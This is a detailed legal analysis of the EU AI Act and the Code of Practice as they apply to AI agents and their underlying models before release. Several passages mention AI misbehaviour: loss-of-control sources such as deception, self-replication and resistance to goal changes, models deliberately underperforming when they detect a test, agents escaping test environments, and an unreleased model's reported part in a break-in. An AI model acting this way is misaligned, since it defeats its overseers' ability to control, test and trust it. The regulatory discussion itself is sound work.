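Suppose the travel company in Madrid expands its product into a general office agent, and the accounting firm in Lyon uses it to rank job applicants. Under Article 25(1), anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk, puts their own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies one takes over the provider's duties. The firm in Lyon has changed none of the agent's code, but because it uses the agent for recruitment, one of the Act's sensitive areas, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to carry out the conformity assessment.

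The Madrid company stops being the provider of that system, but it has to help its successor, since an accounting firm could hardly assess the agent without that help. The AI Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), specifies that the first provider must hand over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and ways the agent fails, and give targeted access for testing.

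The Madrid company can avoid all this if it has "clearly specified" that customers must not turn its agent into a high-risk system. One sentence in the terms of service would probably be enough, because the amended article does not require a provider to block such uses or check for them. Every provider of a general agent therefore has a reason to include that sentence, even if it knows that customers use the agent for recruitment. The firm in Lyon would then have to assess the agent without the documents. A developer that really does not want its holiday planner used in a hospital deserves some protection, but it would be better if that protection depended on the developer taking reasonable steps to prevent the use.

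The clause is also badly drafted. If the first provider has ruled out high-risk uses, the whole paragraph "shall not apply", including the sentence that ends that provider's responsibility. On a literal reading, the Madrid company would remain a provider of the recruitment system because it had forbidden that use. The drafters almost certainly meant to remove only the duty to help, because that is the only consequence they mention.

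The firm in Lyon might try Article 25(4) instead. Under the amended text, the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its models, systems or tools must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs. The exemption for suppliers of free and open-source tools does not cover suppliers of general-purpose models. The firm could therefore ask the model's developer, and arguably the Madrid company, for an agreement, though a supplier that does not want the business can decline to sign.

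Article 25 belongs to the postponed high-risk rules, so it does not apply to recruitment systems until 2 December 2027.

### Release and first use

Both kinds of release can happen without a sale. A company places a system or model on the EU market when it first supplies it there for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. It puts a system into service when it supplies the system for first use in the EU, including its own use, for the system's intended purpose.

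Under the Act, only systems can be put into service, not models. Article 2(1)(a), which sets out which providers the Act applies to, likewise mentions models only in connection with placing on the market. So if a laboratory's staff in Dublin start using its new agent, the plain text suggests that the laboratory has put a system into service but has not yet taken any step that has legal effect for the model inside it.

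The European Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include offering it through an API, uploading it for download, copying it onto a customer's servers and building it into a phone app. But the Commission also lists a model that a company uses for internal processes, even if no customer ever has access to it, when those processes are essential for providing a product or service to third parties or affect the rights of people in the EU.

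### Where research ends

Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models from the Act if they are developed specifically for scientific research and development and put into service only for that purpose. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development work on any system or model until its provider places it on the market or puts it into service, but this exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Article 3(63), which defines a general-purpose model, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before release.

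A small model that a laboratory trains only to study how deception arises would be exempt under Article 2(6) for as long as it exists. Article 2(8) exempts the laboratory's next commercial agent while engineers test it in a closed environment, but that exemption ends when the agent is released.

Recital 25 of the AI Act, as reproduced in the AI Act Explorer, distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which is exempt only before release or first use. Under the same recital, any other AI system that may be used to conduct research remains subject to the Act, so an agent is not exempt merely because it does research. For example, scientific research is not the sole purpose of an agent that also drafts contracts.

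Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, argues that a general-purpose model does not become exempt just because a scientist uses it, since Article 2(6) requires both the development and the use to be for science. Recital 109 is looser, lifting the duties for models from people who "develop or use" them for scientific research, but Pistillo argues that a recital cannot override an article.

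The Act does not define scientific research. Pistillo borrows a definition from REACH, the EU's chemicals law, which distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products and processes. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research can extend to full-scale production. Applied to AI, this would exempt models built for research into how neural networks work inside, and "model organisms", which researchers deliberately train to have a flaw so that they can study it. It would not exempt research to find a better training method for the next product.

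The comparison with chemicals law is useful for judging purpose but weak for judging scale. Pistillo himself points to the Large Hadron Collider, which is enormous and plainly scientific, and notes that EU data protection law defines scientific research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work. A laboratory would surely cite that law instead of the one on chemicals. Purposes also mix, since a method discovered out of curiosity may end up in the next commercial model. Even without the comparison, the words "sole purpose" in Article 2(6) exclude nearly every general-purpose agent from the exemption.

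### A duty that can begin before training

One duty can arise before the model exists. Under Article 52(1), a provider must notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, once a model's training compute passes 10^25 operations or it becomes known that it will. Since laboratories reserve computing capacity long in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two weeks begin then. If it is below, the laboratory has to keep tracking its compute during training and afterwards.

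In its notification, the provider must give the estimated compute to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25, and explain how it arrived at the estimate. The provider may argue that the model will not match the most advanced ones and so should not count as carrying systemic risk. It cannot argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way of dealing with systemic risk, not as evidence that there is none. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can still designate the model as carrying systemic risk and fine the provider.

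The notification alerts the Commission to a model perhaps months before anyone has built an agent on it, whereas manufacturers of ordinary products such as toasters don't have to notify any authority. But the notification does not have to show what the model can do or whether it is safe. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU before release, so that the authorities have a contact.

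The early notification duty is hard to reconcile with the research exclusions. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still in development, and a provider is somebody who places a model on the market, so strictly speaking nobody seems to owe the notification before release. The sensible reading is that the duty applies to a laboratory that plans to release the model, as the European Commission appears to assume when it refers to models "to be placed on the EU market". A laboratory that means to keep a model to itself, or says it has not decided, can argue that it has nothing to notify.

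### Agents that stay inside the company

Laboratories often use their agents and models long before customers do. Pistillo notes that OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before its public release. Google has used its coding agent AlphaEvolve to improve its data centres, chip design and AI training, including the training of the models AlphaEvolve runs on. A Californian law, Senate Bill 53, expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use. The AI Act contains no such provision. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) again raised the question of whether the Act covers internal use, after an unreleased research model took part in a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

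Pistillo makes the fullest case for covering internal use. The AI safety organisation where he works first published it as a memorandum, which is summarised in Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025). He calls the question open but argues that the Act covers much internal use, and he finds four possible grounds for this in Article 2(1).

The best of them is putting an agent into service for one's own use. This requires no customer, so a laboratory that gives a finished agent to its staff in Dublin seems to fit the wording exactly.

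Pistillo also considers whether internal use could count as placing on the market. The EU's 2023 regulation on products linked to deforestation treats use in a company's own business as commercial activity. If the AI Act were read the same way, a laboratory would place an agent on the market by giving it to its own engineers. He doubts this reading because it would leave little difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

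Under Article 2(1)(b), the Act also applies to deployers in the EU, and a laboratory's European office could be a deployer of the laboratory's own agent.

Under Article 2(1)(c), the Act applies to providers and deployers outside the EU if the output of their AI system is used in the EU. Pistillo gives the example of an agent that does research outside the EU, with the results going to colleagues in Europe. It is unclear how far this rule extends. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) warns that even for ordinary products, the line between intended use in the EU and incidental use further downstream remains uncertain.

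These arguments mostly concern AI systems. A typical internal agent, such as one that writes code, is not usually high-risk, so its provider would have few duties even if the Act plainly applied. The duties that matter most for a powerful unreleased agent, such as assessing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents, belong to the provider of the model. Only the doubtful reading of "placing on the market" would apply the Act to the model directly.

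Pistillo relies on Recital 97, which also stops a laboratory from avoiding the duties on its model by building it into an agent. The recital covers a provider's own systems that it has "put into service" as well as those it has sold. If internal use puts the agent into service, the model inside counts as placed on the market. This would cover practically every internal agent, because a model has to be part of a larger system before it can act. He adds that the opposite result would be perverse, since the Act would then cover internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but not those built on the most capable ones.

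That is a good argument, but Recital 97 goes on to say that the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo quotes this only in a footnote. The recital then adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. A supporter of broad coverage can read that as covering the most powerful models even in purely internal use. A laboratory can reply that "relevant" obligations are those that already apply, and that none apply to a model that nobody has placed on the market.

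Pistillo's use of recitals also gives the laboratory a point in its favour. The Court of Justice has held that a recital can help interpret a rule but cannot itself be one. Pistillo relies on this principle to dismiss Recital 109, yet he needs Recital 97 to treat internal use as a market release, which the definitions in the articles do not obviously cover. He can fairly say that "placing on the market" is vague enough to need interpretation, while Article 2(6) is clear, but his argument still depends heavily on a recital.

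The research exclusions are also ambiguous. Pistillo reads Article 2(8) as covering work done on a model before its first use, but not work the model does afterwards. That seems right, because otherwise a company could have an agent do all its research and classify that work as testing. But Article 3(63) excludes models "used for research" before release, which could mean either models being studied or models carrying out the research. If it includes the latter, a laboratory's strongest model could be used for years to develop the next one before counting as a general-purpose model.

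On balance, the broad reading is stronger for systems in use in the EU than for models. For models, the Commission has taken a middle position that covers internal processes essential to a product or service. A laboratory could call an agent's work inessential if the agent only tidies up meeting notes, but would struggle to do so if the agent writes much of the code for its commercial products.

### The same agent in four places

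Take a laboratory in California whose engineers use an unreleased agent to write code and run experiments for its next model. The model behind the agent comes from a new pre-training run and carries systemic risk. The two readings of the Act give these results:

| Who uses the agent | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Staff in California and Dublin | Duties for system and model begin with first use in Dublin | At most a few duties for the system; those for the model wait for release |
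| Staff in California only, with results going to the EU | The system is probably covered, the model perhaps | Neither is covered before release |
| Staff in California only, with no link to the EU | Neither is covered | Neither is covered |
| A few chosen firms in the EU | Both are covered | Both are covered |

The Dublin office matters most. If the laboratory waits six months before public release, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, the model would be subject to the Act during those months only under the broad reading. How the staff use the agent also matters. If the Dublin office used it to rank job applicants, that would affect the rights of people in the EU, and even a cautious reader of the Commission's guidelines would probably count the model as placed on the market.

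If the laboratory has no staff in the EU, the best argument for the broad reading fails, because the laboratory's own use no longer takes place there. Article 2(1)(c) might still cover the system if the agent's results went to European colleagues, but that provision does not mention models. To cover the model, the Commission would have to argue that the agent's work was essential to a service the laboratory sells in Europe. A laboratory could therefore easily reduce its legal risk by keeping the agent away from its Dublin office. This would not make the agent less dangerous, because an agent that escapes from a test in California can reach a computer in Europe just as easily.

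The result may change if the unreleased agent uses a further-trained version of a model already on the EU market. That model's provider already has duties, including continuous assessment of any systemic risk, and the Commission treats everything after the large pre-training run as the same model. The Commission does not discuss this case, but its reasoning seems to extend those duties to the unreleased version, wherever the staff are located. The dispute would then mainly be about models from new pre-training runs, which outsiders know least about.

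Releasing a model to only a few chosen firms does not postpone the duties, because the definition of placing on the market sets no minimum number of customers. If a single firm in the EU gets commercial access, even free of charge, the laboratory has placed the model on the market. Anthropic gave only limited access to its Mythos model, and Mondaq's *New era of compliance in the EU for large general-purpose AI models* notes that the guidance on reducing systemic risk recommends such measures, including staged access and vetted users.

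If a laboratory gives its model only to chosen firms in the United States, and they use it only there, the laboratory has not yet placed the model on the EU market. If one of those firms then uses the model in a product it sells in the EU, the laboratory becomes the model's provider unless it clearly excluded the EU.

Testing by outsiders is harder to classify. If the laboratory hires experts in Berlin to attack the agent in a closed environment, their work is testing before release, which Article 2(8) excludes. A bank in Frankfurt that runs a six-month "test" of the agent on its customers' accounts is using it in real-world conditions, so the laboratory could not rely on that exclusion.

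## What the provider of the underlying model must do before release

A provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market has four main duties under Article 53 of the AI Act. If the model carries systemic risk, Article 55 adds four more. The law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* reproduces both articles with their recitals, but these texts specify little about when a provider must meet each duty. Most of the dates come from the voluntary Code of Practice.

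### Duties of every model provider

The provider has to write technical documentation that explains how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. It must have the documentation ready in case the AI Office or a national authority asks for it.

The laboratory must also give companies that build on the model enough information about what it can and cannot do to meet their own duties under the Act, although the laboratory may protect its trade secrets. For example, if deceptive web pages easily fool the model, the laboratory should tell the travel company in Madrid.

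The provider also needs a copyright policy, including a way to recognise when authors and publishers have reserved their works from text and data mining. It can only respect such a reservation while collecting data, so in practice it needs the policy before training starts. The duty applies even if the provider trained the model in a country with looser rules.

Finally, the provider must summarize the model's training content by completing the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) before release. Slaughter and May notes that the summary must appear on the provider's website and all the model's public distribution channels by the day of release. The summary is useful to copyright holders, but gives the public almost no information about how an agent will behave.

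Developers of free and open-source models can skip the documentation and the information for other companies, unless the model carries systemic risk. They still need the copyright policy and the summary.

The representative that a provider outside the EU must appoint before release is a modest outside check. The representative must verify that the provider has written the documentation and fulfilled its duties under both articles. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office immediately. But the provider chooses its own representative, who checks paperwork and doesn't have to test the model, and providers based in the EU don't need one.

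### Further duties for models with systemic risk

Under Article 55, the provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). It must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and attack.

Article 55 does not specify when providers must evaluate the model. Recital 114 says they should do so "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", but a recital alone cannot create a duty. A provider could hardly claim to have managed the risks of releasing a model it had not yet tested, so the sensible reading is that the duty starts before release. The Code makes this explicit for companies that sign it. In the table below, the timing of the last four duties follows the Code.

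| Duty | Before release | At release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Write it | Have it ready for the authorities | Keep it up to date |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Write it | Make it available | Keep it up to date |
| Copyright policy | Apply it when collecting data | Have it in place | Apply it to any new data |
| Training summary | Complete the form | Publish it | Publish new versions |
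| Evaluation | Run quick tests in training, then a full evaluation | Report the results to the AI Office | Repeat after material changes |
| Risk assessment and mitigation | Add safeguards and decide whether the risk is acceptable | Justify the decision to the AI Office | Monitor the model in use |
| Serious incidents | Set up tracking, and report any that occur | Keep tracking | Send the first report within 2 to 15 days |
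| Security | Protect the model during development | Keep protecting it | Continue until the weights are public or deleted |

### The company's framework

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, drawing on more than 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops, according to the European Commission. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are open to every model provider. The law firm AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists three measures in the transparency chapter: keeping the documentation current, passing on the relevant information, and protecting its quality and integrity.

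The third chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is for providers of models with systemic risk. It divides their obligations under Article 55 into ten commitments, which consist of numbered measures.

A signatory starts with a Safety and Security Framework, a document on how it will handle systemic risk in all its models. Under Measure 1.1, the company sets out when it will run quick tests during training, which levels of capability it treats as risk tiers, and what safeguards each tier requires. It must also estimate when it will build a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The company must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before releasing that model. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of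 approval. After release, the company reviews the framework at least once a year.

The framework also names who in the company is responsible for the risk. A company can satisfy Measure 8.1 by, for example, assigning risk monitoring to an executive who doesn't also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) includes a detailed checklist for this measure, because companies needed more clarity on it than on the rest of the commitment. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote a complete framework for an imaginary developer, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which companies can use as a starting point.

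### From a list of risks to a decision

The company identifies the systemic risks of each model. Measure 2.1 requires it to consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of control (people can no longer reliably direct or shut down the model); large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of many people or of important decision-makers. The company must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to privacy or critical infrastructure. It then develops scenarios for how each risk might occur.

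The provider then evaluates the model. Measure 3.2 includes standard benchmarks and open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Under Appendix 3.2, the testers have to draw out everything the model can do. They should work at least as hard as a realistic attacker would, and guard against the model deliberately underperforming because it has detected a test. They should also have access to a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible. Samwald and colleagues consider 20 business days enough for most evaluations.

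The company then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Under Measure 3.4, the estimate can be a number or a rating such as "moderate". Under Measure 4.1, the company compares the result with its own risk tiers and adds a safety margin in case the tests missed something or the safeguards fail. Under Measure 4.2, it may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to hold back or restrict the model, improve the safeguards and repeat the assessment.

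Measure 4.2 covers the development and use of a model as well as its release, so a signatory promises not to keep training a model, or using it internally, if the risk is unacceptable. This partly fills the gap that the Act's wording leaves for agents that are never released, but only for companies that have signed, and they can withdraw.

### The Model Report and outside evaluators

The company must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it releases the model. The report justifies the decision to proceed and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It also includes the test results, the safeguards and their limitations, the default instructions the company gives the model, and plans for developing the model over the next six months. The company must attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation,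 so that the AI Office can judge the results for itself.

Measure 7.7 allows a delay of up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. The company must then send an interim report without delay, with its reasons for proceeding and any developments that change the risks more widely, but it can send the test results later.

Appendix 3.5 requires independent external evaluation, with two exceptions. One applies if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from trivial differences, and the company must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm. Any model on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as the reference, even if it never went through the Code's procedure, as long as the company knows it well and has no other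 grounds to think its risks unacceptable. This exception doesn't help a company with its strongest new agent, which will normally score higher than any earlier model.

The other exception applies if the company cannot find qualified evaluators despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It may then release the model without them, provided it accounts for the extra uncertainty in its own risk assessment. Some such exception is hard to avoid while there are few qualified evaluators, but it would be more convincing if the AI Office, rather than the company, decided whether the search had been good enough.

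After release, under Measure 3.5, the company also gives an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable released version and to a version with the fewest safeguards, again unless the model is similarly safe or safer. It normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

### Deadlines for serious incidents

Measure 9.3 replaces Article 55's "without undue delay" with fixed periods, which start when the company learns that its model was involved or reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

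| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights or their escape | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

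A power cut comes before a death in this list, presumably because a failing grid or a stolen model can do further damage within hours. The company updates its report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then sends a final version within 60 days. The commitment covers a model's whole life, including development, so an agent that escapes its test environment before release can trigger a report.

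### Provisions on agents

On its help desk, the European Commission points to these parts of the chapter as the ones that deal with autonomy and the use of tools:

| Provision | Subject |
|---|---|
| Measure 5.1, point 7 | Techniques for making groups of AI agents safe, such as ways to identify them and monitor incidents |
| Appendix 1.3.1, points 5 and 7 | Ability to operate autonomously and to plan far ahead |
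| Appendix 1.3.3, points 1, 4 and 12 | Access to tools, degree of human oversight, interaction with other AI |
| Appendix 3.2, second paragraph | Testing under the conditions in which people will use the model |

These provisions differ in strength. Measure 5.1 lists techniques only as examples of safeguards, so a signatory can choose others. Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources of risk, which a signatory must consider when identifying risks but need not do anything specific about.

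Appendix 3.2 is firmer and requires a laboratory that plans to sell its model inside an agent with a browser and a payment service to test the model with equivalent tools. The laboratory must also do this if it knows that other companies already use similar models in that way and it cannot rule out such a use of its own. In either case, a laboratory that tested its model only in a chat window would break its commitment.

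Loss of control, one of the four compulsory risks, is mostly about agents too. Its sources, according to Appendix 1.4, include deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and autonomously building or improving other AI. Appendix 4.4 requires the company to run models in isolated environments to reduce the chance that one copies itself to an outside system.

Measure 7.6 covers changes after release. New tools can materially change what a model is able to do. When they do, the company must redo the assessment and finish an updated Model Report before customers get the change. This handles agents' frequent updates better than the Act itself does.

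But these requirements all concern harm on a very large scale. A traveller losing 400 euros to a fraudulent website is not a systemic risk, so a laboratory can follow the whole chapter without asking whether the agent should have checked with the traveller before paying.

### A calendar for an invented model

Suppose a laboratory in California has signed the Code and plans a model that will take 3 × 10^25 operations to train, three times the threshold for systemic risk. It finishes estimating the training compute on the day training begins. The timeline in this example does not account for public holidays.

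| Date | Event or deadline |
|---|---|
| 4 January 2027 | The large pre-training run begins |
| 18 January | Last day to notify the Commission, which the laboratory uses |
| 15 February | Last day to approve the framework |
| 22 February | Last day to give the AI Office the framework |
| 1 to 26 March | Public call for outside evaluators, open for 20 business days |
| 3 March | Half the training done; quick tests at a point that the laboratory chose in its framework |
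| 30 April | Training ends |
| 3 to 28 May | Full evaluation by the laboratory and outsiders, 20 business days |
| 2 June | The laboratory's executives decide that the risks are acceptable |
| 15 June | Release. The representative, documentation, copyright policy and training summary must be in place, and the Model Report or an interim version is due |
| 24 June | The laboratory learns that the model played a part in a serious computer break-in |
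| 29 June | First incident report due |
| 6 July | Full Model Report due, if the laboratory used the whole delay |
| 8 July | The laboratory approves an updated report and lets the model operate users' desktops |
| 15 July | Last day to give the AI Office the updated report |

The AI Office knows about the model almost five months before release, receives the framework soon afterwards, and can ask questions during that time. But the laboratory doesn't have to send it any evaluation results until 15 June, a week after the first report of a break-in. Similarly, the laboratory must finish the new assessment for the July update before the model controls anyone's desktop, but the AI Office may not receive it until a week later.

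The laboratory largely decides the spring dates. It could evaluate for longer, or for less time if it could justify that, and the Code sets no minimum interval between the decision on 2 June and the release. If the model is still among the laboratory's most capable, the next regular update of the report is due by mid-January 2028, six months after the July update, unless the model has not changed or a stronger one is about to replace it.

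### Why this is not an approval

On 2 June, the laboratory's executives make the decision, using risk tiers the laboratory defined and tests it designed or commissioned. The laboratory does not have to wait for a reply after sending the Model Report. If the AI Office read the report on 15 June and found the safety case weak, the model would already be on sale. The Office could then start to use its powers to investigate, order changes and impose fines.

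The good-faith condition for a late report is the closest thing to a decision by the AI Office, and it affects only when the full report is due. A laboratory that failed the condition would have to deliver the full report on time, but could still release the model that day. Governments don't need to have a say in the release either. Under Measure 1.1, a company's framework describes "whether and, if so, by what process" outside parties influence the decision to proceed, so the company can write that they don't.

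In practice, providers and the AI Office have more contact than the deadlines suggest. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues", in which the AI Office has discussed risk assessment with providers since 2025. Officials can raise a problem as soon as they see it, and a sensible provider would listen to an authority that can fine it later, but it has no duty to delay release until the officials are satisfied.

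The procedure still does more for accountability than a voluntary safety policy, because the laboratory must commit in writing to its reasons for release and to the conditions under which those reasons would fail. If one of those conditions is met and the laboratory does nothing, the AI Office can much more easily make a case against it.

### Who has signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Meta did sign a separate code on labelling AI-generated content in 2026, according to the Commission, but that code does not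 cover systemic risk.

Articles 53 and 55 bind every provider they cover, whether or not it signs the Code of Practice. Signing signals an "intent to adhere", according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). It gives the company an accepted way to show that it complies with the law, and the Commission focuses on whether the company keeps to the Code. In the Code's early days, the Commission also promised to treat signatories that had not yet fully implemented it as acting in good faith. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

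This is weaker protection than companies get from following a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Following a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption of compliance that following the Code does not, and the Code states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

A company that does not sign the Code must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the Code. It also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Signatories can leave at any time, and the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years.

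### Objections from both sides

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the company refused to sign because the Code creates legal uncertainty and contains "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook* adds that he pointed to the "Stop the Clock" petition, which 40 large businesses had signed. Kroet (2025) reported that Meta also thinks the Code restricts innovation. According to Bertuzzi, the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

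Kaplan is partly right about the scope. Article 55 doesn't mention outside evaluators, and Recital 114 allows either internal or external testing, whereas the Code makes external testing the rule. The Commission also suggests the Code as the yardstick for companies that decline to sign it, which weakens the usual reply that nobody has to sign. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now expects providers to have signed or to comply with the three chapters "another way". His law firm represents model providers in the EU, so he has seen the requests at first hand. For a company in Meta's position, the Code is voluntary mainly in form. Still, a company that dislikes a particular measure can propose a better one, which would be much harder if the same rules were in the Act itself.

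Critics on the other side think the Code leaves too much to the companies. Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledge that it contains extensive measures against misuse and cyberattacks, which the Act itself covers only lightly, but they argue that giving providers so much discretion could weaken the limits on agents. Signatories also sit on a taskforce on applying the Code, which the AI Office leads and which first met in January 2026 (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model developers see EU launch task force*). The taskforce is useful for settling technical questions, but it gives the companies another chance to influence how strictly the AI Office interprets their commitments.

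In November 2026, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders to complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify those declarations, for example on computing use and evaluation results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

This criticism is more serious than Meta's, because the procedure depends on the quality of tests the company runs or commissions. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and outside evaluators may notice if something is wrong. But the only raw test material a signatory must always send is the five random samples from each evaluation, which the company draws itself, and any full record that materially shaped its view of a risk.

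## What the provider of the agent itself must do before release

The Madrid company that builds an office agent on the laboratory's model has its own duties before release, which depend more on how it describes the agent than on what the agent can do. If the description makes the agent high-risk, the company must complete a conformity assessment before the first sale. Otherwise the Act imposes some bans and transparency rules, and the company can sell the agent without compiling evidence that it is safe.

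### Intended purpose

Outside regulated products, an AI system is high-risk if its intended purpose includes one of the uses listed in Annex III. Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, advertising, sales material and technical documentation. This definition is easy to apply to a program that only ranks CVs, but harder to apply to a general office agent that can also rank CVs, because its provider may never have mentioned recruitment.

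One paragraph of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) covers providers whose material presents a system as suitable for almost any kind of work without consistently ruling out high-risk uses. The Commission would treat such uses as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly if they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them.

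The guidelines are not binding. They were due on 2 February 2026 but came out on 19 May, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026). The consultation on them closed on 23 July. In early September, the European Commission's help desk page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* still described them as a draft.

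### An agent "for any office task"

Suppose the accounting firm in Lyon again uses the Madrid company's agent to rank job applicants. Under the draft guidelines, the result depends on the sales material:

| How the Madrid company presents the agent | High-risk at release? | Who must assess the recruitment system? |
|---|---|---|
| "For any office task", with no exclusions | Yes | The Madrid company |
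| The same, with recruitment excluded in the terms of service but shown in an advertisement | Yes | The Madrid company |
| For office tasks other than high-risk uses, which all its material clearly excludes | No | The firm in Lyon |
| Only for travel and expenses | No | The firm in Lyon |

In the first two cases, the Madrid company has to assess the agent before selling it, even if no customer uses it for recruitment. The firm in Lyon has not changed the agent's purpose, so it remains a deployer. In the other two cases, the firm changes the purpose and becomes the provider under Article 25. The sentence in the terms of service that frees the Madrid company from helping the new provider is therefore useful only if the company's other material is consistent with it.

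A court might reject this reading. The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose, yet the Commission uses foreseeability to decide what that purpose includes. Article 25 also covers customers who turn a general-purpose system into a high-risk one, which suggests that lawmakers expected many general-purpose systems to start outside the high-risk category. Even so, sorting job applicants is an office task, and if a company advertises an agent for any office task, it seems fair to treat sorting applicants as part of the agent's intended purpose. The case is weaker against a company that gives a long list of example uses and merely leaves out recruitment.

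The law firm Hogan Lovells calls the Commission's approach "a very significant expansion" of the high-risk rules, which could then cover chatbots and agents. DLA Piper sees it as effectively a presumption against broadly marketed tools, and notes that many providers openly promote their tools for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions.

The practical effect may be smaller than the lawyers fear. An agent sold for any office task could also be used to grade trainees or judge whether someone can repay a loan, and the provider would have to show that it was fit for all such uses. Few companies would attempt that when they could carefully word all their material to exclude those uses, so few agents would likely be assessed. Customers who ignored the exclusions would become providers, although they know much less about the agent than the company that built it. The exclusions would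 still have some value, because a company that used them could no longer advertise its agent to recruiters.

### Exempt tasks

Even within the sensitive areas, Article 6(3) exempts a system that performs only a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepares for an assessment. The European Commission gives examples from recruitment:

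| Task | Position under the draft |
|---|---|
| Organise CVs in a searchable database | Exempt |
| Check a professional registration against an official register | Exempt |
| Schedule interviews | Exempt |
| Write a job description from skills a recruiter has listed | Exempt |
| Decide which skills the job requires | High-risk |
| Search professional websites and draw up a shortlist | High-risk |
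| Rank applicants for a recruiter who makes the final decision | High-risk |

An office agent might do all of this in one afternoon. The exemption applies to systems, not individual requests, so the harmless tasks don't make an agent exempt if its purpose also includes ranking. A provider also can't avoid the rules by dividing the work among several smaller agents, because the Commission would assess linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. Another passage appears to deny the exemption to any component of an agentic system. The Commission probably did not intend this, because elsewhere it lets genuinely separable procedural functions keep the exemption.

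Having a person approve each result does not change the classification either, because human oversight is itself a requirement for high-risk systems. Systems that profile people cannot be exempted. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as a person's performance at work, and an agent that scores applicants on their likely success would normally do this.

The provider decides for itself whether an exemption applies. It must record its reasons before release, show them to an authority on request, and register the system in an EU database. The European Parliament and Council shortened the registration form in July 2026. The provider must still name the exemption it relies on but no longer has to summarise why it applies, so outsiders can see only which exemption it claims.

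An agent can also be high-risk as a safety component of a regulated product. An agent that controls a lift's doors could qualify, but one that only books the lift's maintenance visits normally would not. The Omnibus excludes systems used solely for convenience, automation or user assistance, unless their failure would endanger health or safety.

### What a high-risk agent must satisfy

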